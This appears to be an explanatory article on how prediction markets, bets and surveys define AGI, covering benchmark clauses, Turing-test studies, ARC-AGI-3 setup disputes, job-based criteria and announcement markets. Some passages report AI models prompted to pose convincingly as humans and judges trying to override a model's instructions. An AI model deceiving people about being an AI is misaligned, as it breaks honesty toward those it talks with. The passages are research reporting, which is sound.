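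The third clause measures expert knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject and an average of 90%. A March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 40% in the other would average (56 × 91 + 40)/57, or just over 90%. It would pass the newer rule and fail the older one. The change also affects Manifold's traders, because their market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus but displays the older version. Leading models' published averages passed 90% in 2024, so the newer clause appears to be met.

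The remaining clause requires the system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding problems. The system gets one answer per problem, whereas a looser measure would let it generate many programs and submit the best. Current models write software well enough that 90% is probably within reach, but this is an inference from other tests. Developers now advertise results on harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, features Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional-level tasks.

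### What GPT-4.5 passed in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat by text with a person and an AI system at the same time, then pick the person. The participants were psychology undergraduates and paid online volunteers, and the results cover 1,023 games. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did no better than ELIZA.

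GPT-4.5 needed a detailed prompt to do this. Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet slang, doesn't know much about the world and mostly answers in fewer than five words. With only a basic instruction to appear human, it won 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen do not think the detailed prompt makes the result less genuine, since a developer could train a model to behave that way without one.

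Judges who could not tell the machine from a person would pick it as the human about half the time. These judges picked it 73% of the time, so they must have noticed differences and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a "high quality" Turing test, pointed out that they would have done better by choosing at random.

Nothing in the study meets the two-hour standard. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they made strange remarks to see how the other side would react, or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few tried either. An informed judge with two hours could use both methods repeatedly, and could send a photograph and ask about it. A persona that gives five-word answers would also start to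 seem suspicious eventually.

Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were not consistently better at spotting the machines. But Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts or reward correct answers, and they suggest that future studies do both and use longer conversations.

### Tests that end, and tests nobody runs

The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as ambiguous, so none of its five forecasters received a score. The possible answers included dates after 2100, and a resolver might have argued for that answer because the contest was defunct.

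The "weakly general AI" question is still usable because it requires a test of the Loebner type, not the medal itself. But the contest used to provide the judges, the procedure and a regular occasion to hold the test. Without it, someone has to decide what a silver-level test would have been. On Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. In December 2024, the question had closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved.

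A test can also be specified without anyone organising it. Manifold's Turing test market resolves to the year in which a system "capable of passing" exists, and one trader asked how anybody could know that current AI would not pass. Another replied that no tests seemed to be planned and that a sufficiently deceptive AI would be hard and unwise to build. Companies train their models to be honest about being AI, and a judge could also identify a model by asking for something its company's rules forbid and seeing it refuse. A failure might therefore reflect the company's policies rather than the model's ability. Jones and Bergen found that a prompt can be enough to make a commercial model pose as a person, at least for five minutes, so honesty training does not rule out a pass, though it gives companies a reason not to run the test themselves.

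Anyone with access to an AI model can run MMLU or APPS cheaply. A two-hour Turing test needs judges, human participants and an organiser whom both sides trust, and the model car task needs a robot. These two requirements will probably take longest to resolve, even if the underlying abilities for all the tests arrive together.

### Tests in the training data

MMLU and APPS have been public for years, and text from public tests can easily end up in companies' training data. A model that memorised the answers would pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The SAT clause originally included a limit of ten exams to prevent this, but a resolver could not verify that a model met it. The private tests that Burnell and colleagues recommend would avoid the problem, but some organisation has to keep the questions secret and run the tests.

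ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, some public and some not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, against 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The public games may be easier, so the gap does not prove that the model had seen them before. But if a question specifies only "ARC-AGI-3", the resolver has to choose between the two figures.

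Conversation is harder to memorise, because judges can ask anything. Developers can still train models to show traits that judges associate with people, such as slang, typing errors and ignorance. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges decided a participant was human because it did not know something they thought an AI should know.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a result can depend on the test setup, the software and conditions under which the model takes the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which an AI gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions the AI needs with the number people need.

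The foundation's standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface. Models can carry forward notes they choose to write, but the setup discards their private reasoning after each move. OpenAI complained in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh every turn. The model also lost its oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

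By September ARC Prize was reporting scores for both the standard setup and one adapted to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. ARC Prize also tested how the scores changed with "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
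|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning turned off in the adapted setup than at maximum effort in the standard one. A question requiring "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have resolved Yes on any of the adapted runs and on none of the standard ones. At a threshold of 99%, one run in twelve would have passed.

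News coverage did not make this clearer. OpenAI's launch page said Astra "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits the outlet's own launch report compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had taken the test on the standard setup. A resolver who relied on press reports could easily have made the same comparison.

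In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to do so and that users complained about its faults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that month quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the model on the standard setup. He also gave 79% on that setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for which ARC Prize lists a best score of 97.72%. The answer to a question about which company's model does better would therefore be OpenAI if it used best scores, but Anthropic if it used the standard setup.

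The adapted setup is arguably closer to the conditions people were tested under, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but this is debatable. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to handle the standard setup, deciding for itself what to write down. In another experiment, Astra could also write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people ARC Prize tested had no such tools.

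Even the human score is open to dispute. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the public game records that the average human tester would score 48%. For the previous version of the test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each task solved it, which describes what a group can do between them. If a question requires a "human-level score" without giving a number, the resolver could defend a pass mark of either 48% or 100%, and Astra's 62.7% falls between the two.

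### Two wagers

Private bets have the same problems, and two of them have unusually detailed terms. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the winner's charity.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. A committee of three, with one member from each side of the wager and a neutral third, chooses three judges and three human participants. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

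| Turing test | Length | Judges | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes for both chats | Students and online volunteers | Judges cannot reliably pick the person |
| "General AI" question | 2 hours | People told to unmask the machine | "Reliably" passing, though one good demonstration is enough |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | 2 hours per candidate | Three people chosen by the committee | Convincing two judges and ranking high enough |

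The ranking condition is quite strict. A computer indistinguishable from the people would be as likely as each of them to rank near the bottom, so it would fail a fair share of trials by luck. The rules also require at least three trials per session but don't set how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide. Leaving the ranking aside, a computer with an even chance of convincing each judge has a 50% chance of convincing at least two of the three in one trial. Over three independent trials, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding every time.

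This wager addresses the problem that nobody runs the test, because the Long Now Foundation, which administers it, plans a final session in 2029. Either side can ask for an earlier session if it finds the money. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to Metaculus forecasters, who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning in October 2025. An early session could produce a result before 2028, but the bet gives nobody a strong reason to hold one.

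The second wager began as a challenge to Elon Musk. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how Gary Marcus offered Musk a bet on a list of AI tasks, other people raised the pot to $500,000, and Musk never replied. At the end of 2024 Marcus agreed on a new list with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

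- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
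- write screenplays that could win an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage class four of these as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do at least two of the hardest four for Brundage to win, so an AI could match ordinary professionals at everything on the list and Brundage could still lose. Marcus would donate $2,000 if he lost and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage's side breaks even only at a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. They have since promised to donate those amounts whatever happens, and the winner chooses where their own money goes.

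The terms explicitly cover untested abilities. The judges are to decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline at modest cost, perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A system does not fail merely because no company had a commercial reason to try the task. The judges can take months and consult anyone. This avoids the deadlock over the Metaculus Turing test, but it leaves a lot to the judges' discretion. For instance, they must agree on what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.

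After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the mathematics task to proofs that rely on results already in computer-checkable libraries, or within a limited amount of further reading. That amount was still "TBA". The AI must convert 20 papers and get every one right, so a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰).

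Unlike the "general AI" question, the bet excludes robotics and covers only cognitive tasks. It allows some tailoring of the AI to each task but not ten completely separate systems. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus expected no single system to do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Both forecasts predate GPT-6 and the mathematical results of 2026, so they are weak evidence of the current odds.

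### Whether a pass would show general ability

The argument for test lists is that they cover varied tasks. A person who can hold a difficult conversation, solve mathematics problems, learn a game and write software can usually do many other things, because human abilities tend to be correlated. An AI system that did all of these without special preparation could probably do things that aren't on the list too. Marcus and Brundage, who disagree about most of AI's prospects, agree that completing eight of their ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality.

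Passing a list of tests is stronger evidence that a system is general if a narrower system would be unlikely to pass. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives a new system a 20% chance of being general and thinks a general system would pass the list 90% of the time. If a narrower system would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is general from 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If developers have prepared their models for these particular tests, a narrower system might pass 60% of the time, and a pass would raise the chance only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. A list that was good evidence in 2020 may therefore be poor evidence after developers have had years to prepare for it.

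The people who design and use these tests are cautious about treating a pass as proof of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra a step change and found that, on the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. It still does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was both impressed and doubtful for much the same reasons as ARC Prize, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the traditional Turing test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposes a new version. Jones and Bergen regard the traditional test as a measure of humanlikeness, which is related to intelligence but not the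 same.

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the market's creator will find it absurd to call the system that resolves the "general AI" question AGI. In April 2026, traders gave this a 76% chance. The figure is weak evidence, because the market had only a handful of traders and the outcome depends on one person's opinion. By the creator's standard, a general AI should have no fundamental limitation that stops it from running a company or developing new medicines, even if it would need more computing power to do so. None of the question's four tests resembles either task.

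A general system can also fail a list of tests. An AI that knew far more than any person might fail a Turing test because it answered too well, and one without robot hands would fail the test of assembling a model car. The Metaculus question could remain open even while either system was doing most of the world's office work.

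## Criteria based on doing people's jobs

A question can also define AI as human-level when using it for office work makes as much sense as hiring a person. Employers already judge whether a worker is worth the money, so the question writer does not have to decide which mental abilities matter. Developers would also find it harder to prepare a model for thousands of different jobs than for four published tests.

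Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* uses a criterion based on doing people's jobs, and Manifold's "before 2028" market uses it as a baseline. Its creator had watched AI do things that once seemed to require AGI, such as explaining jokes, and wanted a definition that no system could meet on a technicality. The definition also had to allow for AGI arriving without drastically changing the world. An earlier version of the Manifold rules required passing a long Turing test, but the creator later dropped that condition. In October 2025 the rules were still a draft, and people were trading despite an instruction not to trade yet.

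### The drop-in remote worker

The market's standard is the "drop-in remote worker", a phrase from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a passage Khoja quotes in *AI and Its Consequences*, this worker joins a company, "is onboarded like a new human hire", messages colleagues and uses the company's software. It can also spend weeks completing a large project alone.

Physical work does not count. The creator also disregards anything the worker has to do in person, however rarely. If an accountant works from home but visits a warehouse once a year to count stock, the AI has to beat the accountant only at the rest of the job.

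An AI fails if it is both slower and more expensive than a person. It could pass if it is slower but much cheaper, or more expensive but much faster, provided that it "commonly" makes sense to use it instead of hiring someone. The question's creator admits not knowing where the threshold lies.

The creator set a stricter criterion in a later comment. Anyone hiring a remote worker must prefer the AI, unless they would pay a fortune for a rare superstar or save money by hiring someone barely literate. The AI must cover "almost all of the Pareto frontier", which here seems to mean the workers for whom nobody else is both better and cheaper. An automatic summary below the rules describes this as a frontier "in task capability", omitting price, but the creator warns traders not to believe these summaries.

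According to another of them, the market will use the DeepMind scale, but the creator has not yet chosen the level. An AI as good as the median professional might satisfy most employers and still not qualify if the creator picks the 90th or 99th percentile.

### What share of jobs

The market has no settled threshold for the share of remote jobs the AI must be able to do. One commenter pointed out that employers might first prefer AI to the cheapest and least skilled workers, and suggested waiting until they prefer it to a median college-educated native speaker in a rich country. The AI model Claude 3.7 drafted a proposal that would require a 90% success rate in at least three fields, such as customer support and data analysis. Three fields would account for a very small part of the remote workforce.

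Other question writers set a percentage of tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from a US database of occupations. Machines only had to do them "collectively", so no single system needed to be general.

A criterion based on a percentage of jobs also needs to define what counts as one job. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, people discussing a bet about AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs asked whether to count individual positions or types of job. Suppose there are ten types of job and one employs 91% of all workers. An AI that can do the other nine covers 90% of the types but only 9% of the positions.

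Forecasters can use the same share of jobs as their criterion and still disagree widely about the date. In the discussion *AI Timelines*, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject estimated when 99% of current fully remote jobs would be automatable. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

### Ability and actual replacement

A rule can be based on the jobs AI has taken over or the jobs it could take over. Replacement shows up in payrolls, but it depends on law, habit and prices as well as on AI's abilities. A country might require a licensed architect to sign every building plan, however good the software is. If chips are scarce, a capable AI could cost more than a salary in 2027 and less in 2028 without any change in its abilities.

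AI could be able to do a job long before people use it for that job. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They add that software spreads much faster, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some people expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade and others expect gradual change, and a core dispute between them is how fast AI will progress and how much barriers to adoption matter.

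Companies may also replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs as well. To cut costs, a company may dismiss staff, cite AI as the reason and accept worse work. A rule that counts lost jobs would then overstate the AI's ability.

Counting only what an AI can do avoids these problems, but then somebody has to test the AI. In Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, a system that its developer uses only internally is enough for a Yes. One commenter bet No because new companies would need years to outcompete old ones and replace half of all knowledge workers. Another replied that the rule requires only a model with the potential to do so. That is probably the right reading, but outsiders could not examine a model that the company never released. Traders on Manifold's "before 2026" market had the same problem. One objected that a percentage of jobs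 measures "logistics and implementation instead of capabilities", and another suggested counting capability alone but conceded that this is "harder to judge".

The two rules can lead to very different probabilities. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, the original claim was that there was a 25% chance AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A participant combined this with a separate claim about how fast AI would spread, and calculated only a 1 in 16 (about 6%) chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030.

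The specific-year market falls between the two. Legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for preferring a human don't count, so the resolver has to imagine what employers would choose if only the work mattered. The AI need not be public, but the market's creator will "err on the side of disbelieving" a company's claims about it. An AI that could do the work in principle doesn't count until someone has turned it into a usable worker. Neither employment statistics nor a company's demonstration would be enough on its own to resolve the market.

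A forecaster can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a single occupation and an employer with few barriers to adoption. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the milestone Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company built the AI, so habit and limited supply should delay adoption less. But no company has to make this choice, so a resolver would have to rely on what its managers say they would do.

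### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The 2047 and 2116 forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed both come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about two milestones and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first released in January 2024. High-level machine intelligence is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions count physical work, exclude roles such as jury service where being human is an advantage, and include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

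| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047, there should be at least a 50% chance that they can do every occupation by then. Yet the survey's 50% date for occupations is 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample.

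Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go. This may have made them think harder about difficult cases. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

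Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's wording contradicts this, because respondents had instructions not to think about adoption. Some may have done so anyway.

The survey therefore shows that the whole presentation of a question can move the median by decades, but not that the word "occupation" caused the 69-year difference. A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the definition of high-level machine intelligence fixed. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year. The dates are now mostly of historical interest, because the respondents had seen no models released after 2023.

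### The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer, more detailed definition of AGI. It reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, whose panel includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

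The institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and the chance before 2028 would be much lower.

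Those dates may be too cautious. The same experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. However, software tasks are only a small part of what the milestone requires.

The institute's milestone is harder to meet than the drop-in standard in some ways and easier in others. An AI that matched the median professional at everything would be a useful employee but would not meet the milestone. But an AI could satisfy the legal part of the definition by beating top lawyers at nine tasks in ten, even if a law firm still had to employ someone for the tenth.

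| Criterion | Work covered | Human to beat | Share of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, specific-year market | Remote, non-physical | Almost anyone worth hiring | Not settled | Must make sense against hiring |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | All, including physical | Human workers | Every task | Below human |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | All, including physical | Human workers | Every occupation | Below human |
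| Forecasting Research Institute | Mainly non-physical occupations | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every occupation | Up to 5 times human |

The institute compares the AI with professionals' performance in 2025, while the Manifold market does not specify a year. The year matters because people also use AI at work. If a lawyer with an AI assistant does twice as much in 2027 as in 2025, an AI working alone has to beat that higher output unless the rules set an earlier baseline.

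A footnote to the institute's post instead defines the milestone as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is well above the 90th percentile, so anyone reusing the forecast in another question should copy the definition from the main text.

### The dispute over the "slow progress" scenario

An earlier survey, which the institute published in November 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It can resolve most customer complaints, match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. The novels it writes still need heavy rewriting, and it rarely solves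 difficult research problems.

A critic objected that this scenario was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", although it described the least progress a respondent could choose. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and calling the scenario "slow" could make rapid progress seem normal.

One of the survey's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that respondents had to pick the scenario that best matched their view, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panellists had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author said the survey had only three scenarios to keep it short, and that other questions in it covered a wider range. A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute added that doing some of the tasks in a job is different from replacing the worker.

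The grantmaker is right about the drop-in standard, because an employer who needs all of a programmer's work done would not prefer an AI that fails half of the eight-hour jobs. The critic's complaint about the missing option is stronger, since the wording "best matching" puts a forecaster who expects no progress in the same group as one who expects a great deal.

The critic and others also found an error in how the institute reported the results. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for the rapid one was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is barely confident of it. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025.

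### Evidence from paid work in 2026

The most direct current measure of AI's ability to do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance assignments. It contains 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, including architecture, software and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good.

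The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index launched. Eight months later, in July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported rates of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since.

If the rate kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach about 46% by the end of 2027. The odds of success rose more than sevenfold in those eight months, and if they kept growing at that pace, the rate would reach about 94% by then. Two data points are too few to tell which projection is closer, so the answer to a question that required 90% before 2028 would be uncertain.

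The right pass mark is also unclear. Evaluators would presumably judge some of a second professional's work to be worse than the first's, so a human-level score is probably below 100%. The resolution criteria should name the leaderboard as well, because the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI each run one.

AI can be worth using even when its automation rate is low. According to Scale AI, the median project takes about 11.5 hours and costs $200. If the AI succeeds 16.1% of the time, a client with such a project saves money on average by trying the AI first, provided that the attempt and checking the result cost less than about $32 (16.1% of $200). This calculation leaves out the delay and assumes that the AI does equally well on cheap and expensive projects. It could then "commonly make sense" to use an AI that fails five times out of six. Such an AI would not meet the creator's stricter wording,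 which requires employers to prefer the AI to a person.

Data from freelance markets show what clients buy. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, covering 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and their hourly rate became more useful. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

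Spending on freelancers is poor evidence of whether a work criterion has been met. Clients may hire fewer people because they now do the work themselves with an AI's help, and better AI can also create projects that employ more people. The index is closer to the specific-year market's criterion, but its projects come with a clear brief and end on delivery, unlike most jobs.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) describes attempts to test messier work. In one, AI managers run a real café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These trials are closer to real jobs, but there are too few to show what AI can do across "almost all" remote jobs.

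### A worker who never learns

In the argument about continual learning on the "before 2026" market, one trader objected that an AI could replace a programmer on a particular code repository without being able to learn from experience. Another accepted the example but thought an AI that could do 50%, 90% or 99% of all remote jobs would very likely have to keep learning.

Whether an employer would mind that an AI doesn't improve on the job depends on how long the job lasts and what the AI costs. Suppose a new employee starts at 60% of an experienced worker's output and improves steadily to 100% over six months, while the AI always produces 80%. If both cost the same, the AI is the better choice for a three-month contract, because the employee averages only 70% over that time. Over a year, the employee averages 90% and is the better choice. If the AI costs half as much as the employee, it produces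 more per dollar however long the job lasts.

Output often isn't interchangeable, although this calculation treats it as if it were. Two cheap assistants who forget every conversation may not replace one who remembers what a client agreed to last spring. Written notes and searchable records would help the AI, although Hendrycks and colleagues would call these workarounds a contortion. The specific-year market is also meant to exclude an AI that stays coherent for hours but cannot plan and solve problems over weeks or months, so a qualifying AI must at least keep track of a long project.

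The objection is therefore correct about the standard as written, because employers pay for the work, not for the learning behind it. Requiring a high share of jobs makes such an AI less likely to pass but does not exclude it. A question writer who considers learning essential to AGI could require the AI to improve as much in its first six months in a job as a typical new employee does. For a deadline at the end of 2027, that six-month trial would have to begin by July.

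## Criteria that wait for an announcement

An announcement criterion leaves the definition of AGI to whoever makes the announcement. A resolver can decide whether OpenAI has announced AGI by reading what OpenAI published, whereas deciding whether an AI could do an accountant's job requires tests, judges or an imagined employer. People who will never agree on what AGI means may still agree on what a company said about it, which is a considerable advantage for a platform that has to pay out real money.

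Public events can still be hard to classify. In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B joined Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, and Fortune (2026) reported that traders on both Kalshi and Polymarket objected to how the platforms settled the question of whether she had performed. Millions of people had seen what she did, but traders disagreed about whether it counted as performing. Kalshi paid 74 cents on each No contract and 26 cents on each Yes, according to the law firm Steptoe. AGI announcements can cause similar disputes, because an executive can suggest in many ways that AGI has arrived without announcing it.

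### The wording of the rules

The main announcement questions differ in who has to speak, what they have to say and by when.

| Question | Speaker | Required statement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | A company | It "officially announces" AGI | Before 2028 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI | It has attained AGI | Several, including before 2028 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative | OpenAI has achieved AGI | Before 2027 |
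| RAND programme | A national government | Its own country has achieved AGI, using that term | 31 July 2026 |

Solflare's copy of Kalshi's OpenAI market gives the rule in one sentence, followed by "Outcome verified from OpenAI." Naming OpenAI as the source reduces the role of journalists' interpretations. But the rule does not specify whether the announcement must be a press release or could be a conference remark or a reply on social media. The any-company market is somewhat stricter because it includes the word "officially", though it does not specify which channels are official.

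Kalshi has written more careful rules for other subjects. Its terms for a contract on announcements by US government agencies exclude leaks, internal drafts, media speculation, court filings, testimony to Congress, and statements by former officials or anyone without authority to speak. They also give examples of what would count, such as a Treasury press release. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee under oath that the company had attained AGI, this would not be an announcement under the agency contract's standard, although it would be better evidence than a press release. The AGI rule is only one sentence long, so a trader has to guess whether Kalshi would treat such testimony the same way.

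Polymarket's rule accepts an announcement from OpenAI or an official representative of the company, which presumably includes a president or a spokesperson but not an engineer. In 2024 an OpenAI employee claimed that the company had already achieved AGI, in the sense of being "better than most humans at most tasks". A question that accepted a claim from any employee would have resolved Yes. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page comparing the rules of prediction markets, notes that Polymarket's version relies on several sources, including a consensus of news reports, with no way to choose between them if they conflict.

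The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question was much more specific. It required a declaration that met four conditions. The declaration had to come from an official government source, such as a head of state, a minister or an agency. It had to be public, use the term "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI", and claim that the government or an organisation in its country had achieved AGI, as "a formal announcement or major claim of achievement". Eight exclusions ruled out, among other things, statements by companies and universities, plans to achieve AGI in future, funding announcements, and officials speaking in a personal capacity.

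The rule has some odd results. A US official's statement that "OpenAI has achieved AGI" could have satisfied it, even if no government agency had examined OpenAI's models. A government's announcement that it had built a "superintelligence" would not have satisfied it, because the rule excluded that word, although most people consider superintelligence a greater achievement than AGI.

The RAND question began by describing AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks, but this definition did not affect the outcome because only the government's words counted, whether or not technical experts agreed with them. A note on rival definitions also misstates DeepMind's scale. It describes "Level 2 AGI" as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, which is how Morris and colleagues describe Emerging AGI, their Level 1. The error was harmless here, but it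 could change the answer to a question that required a system to reach Level 2.

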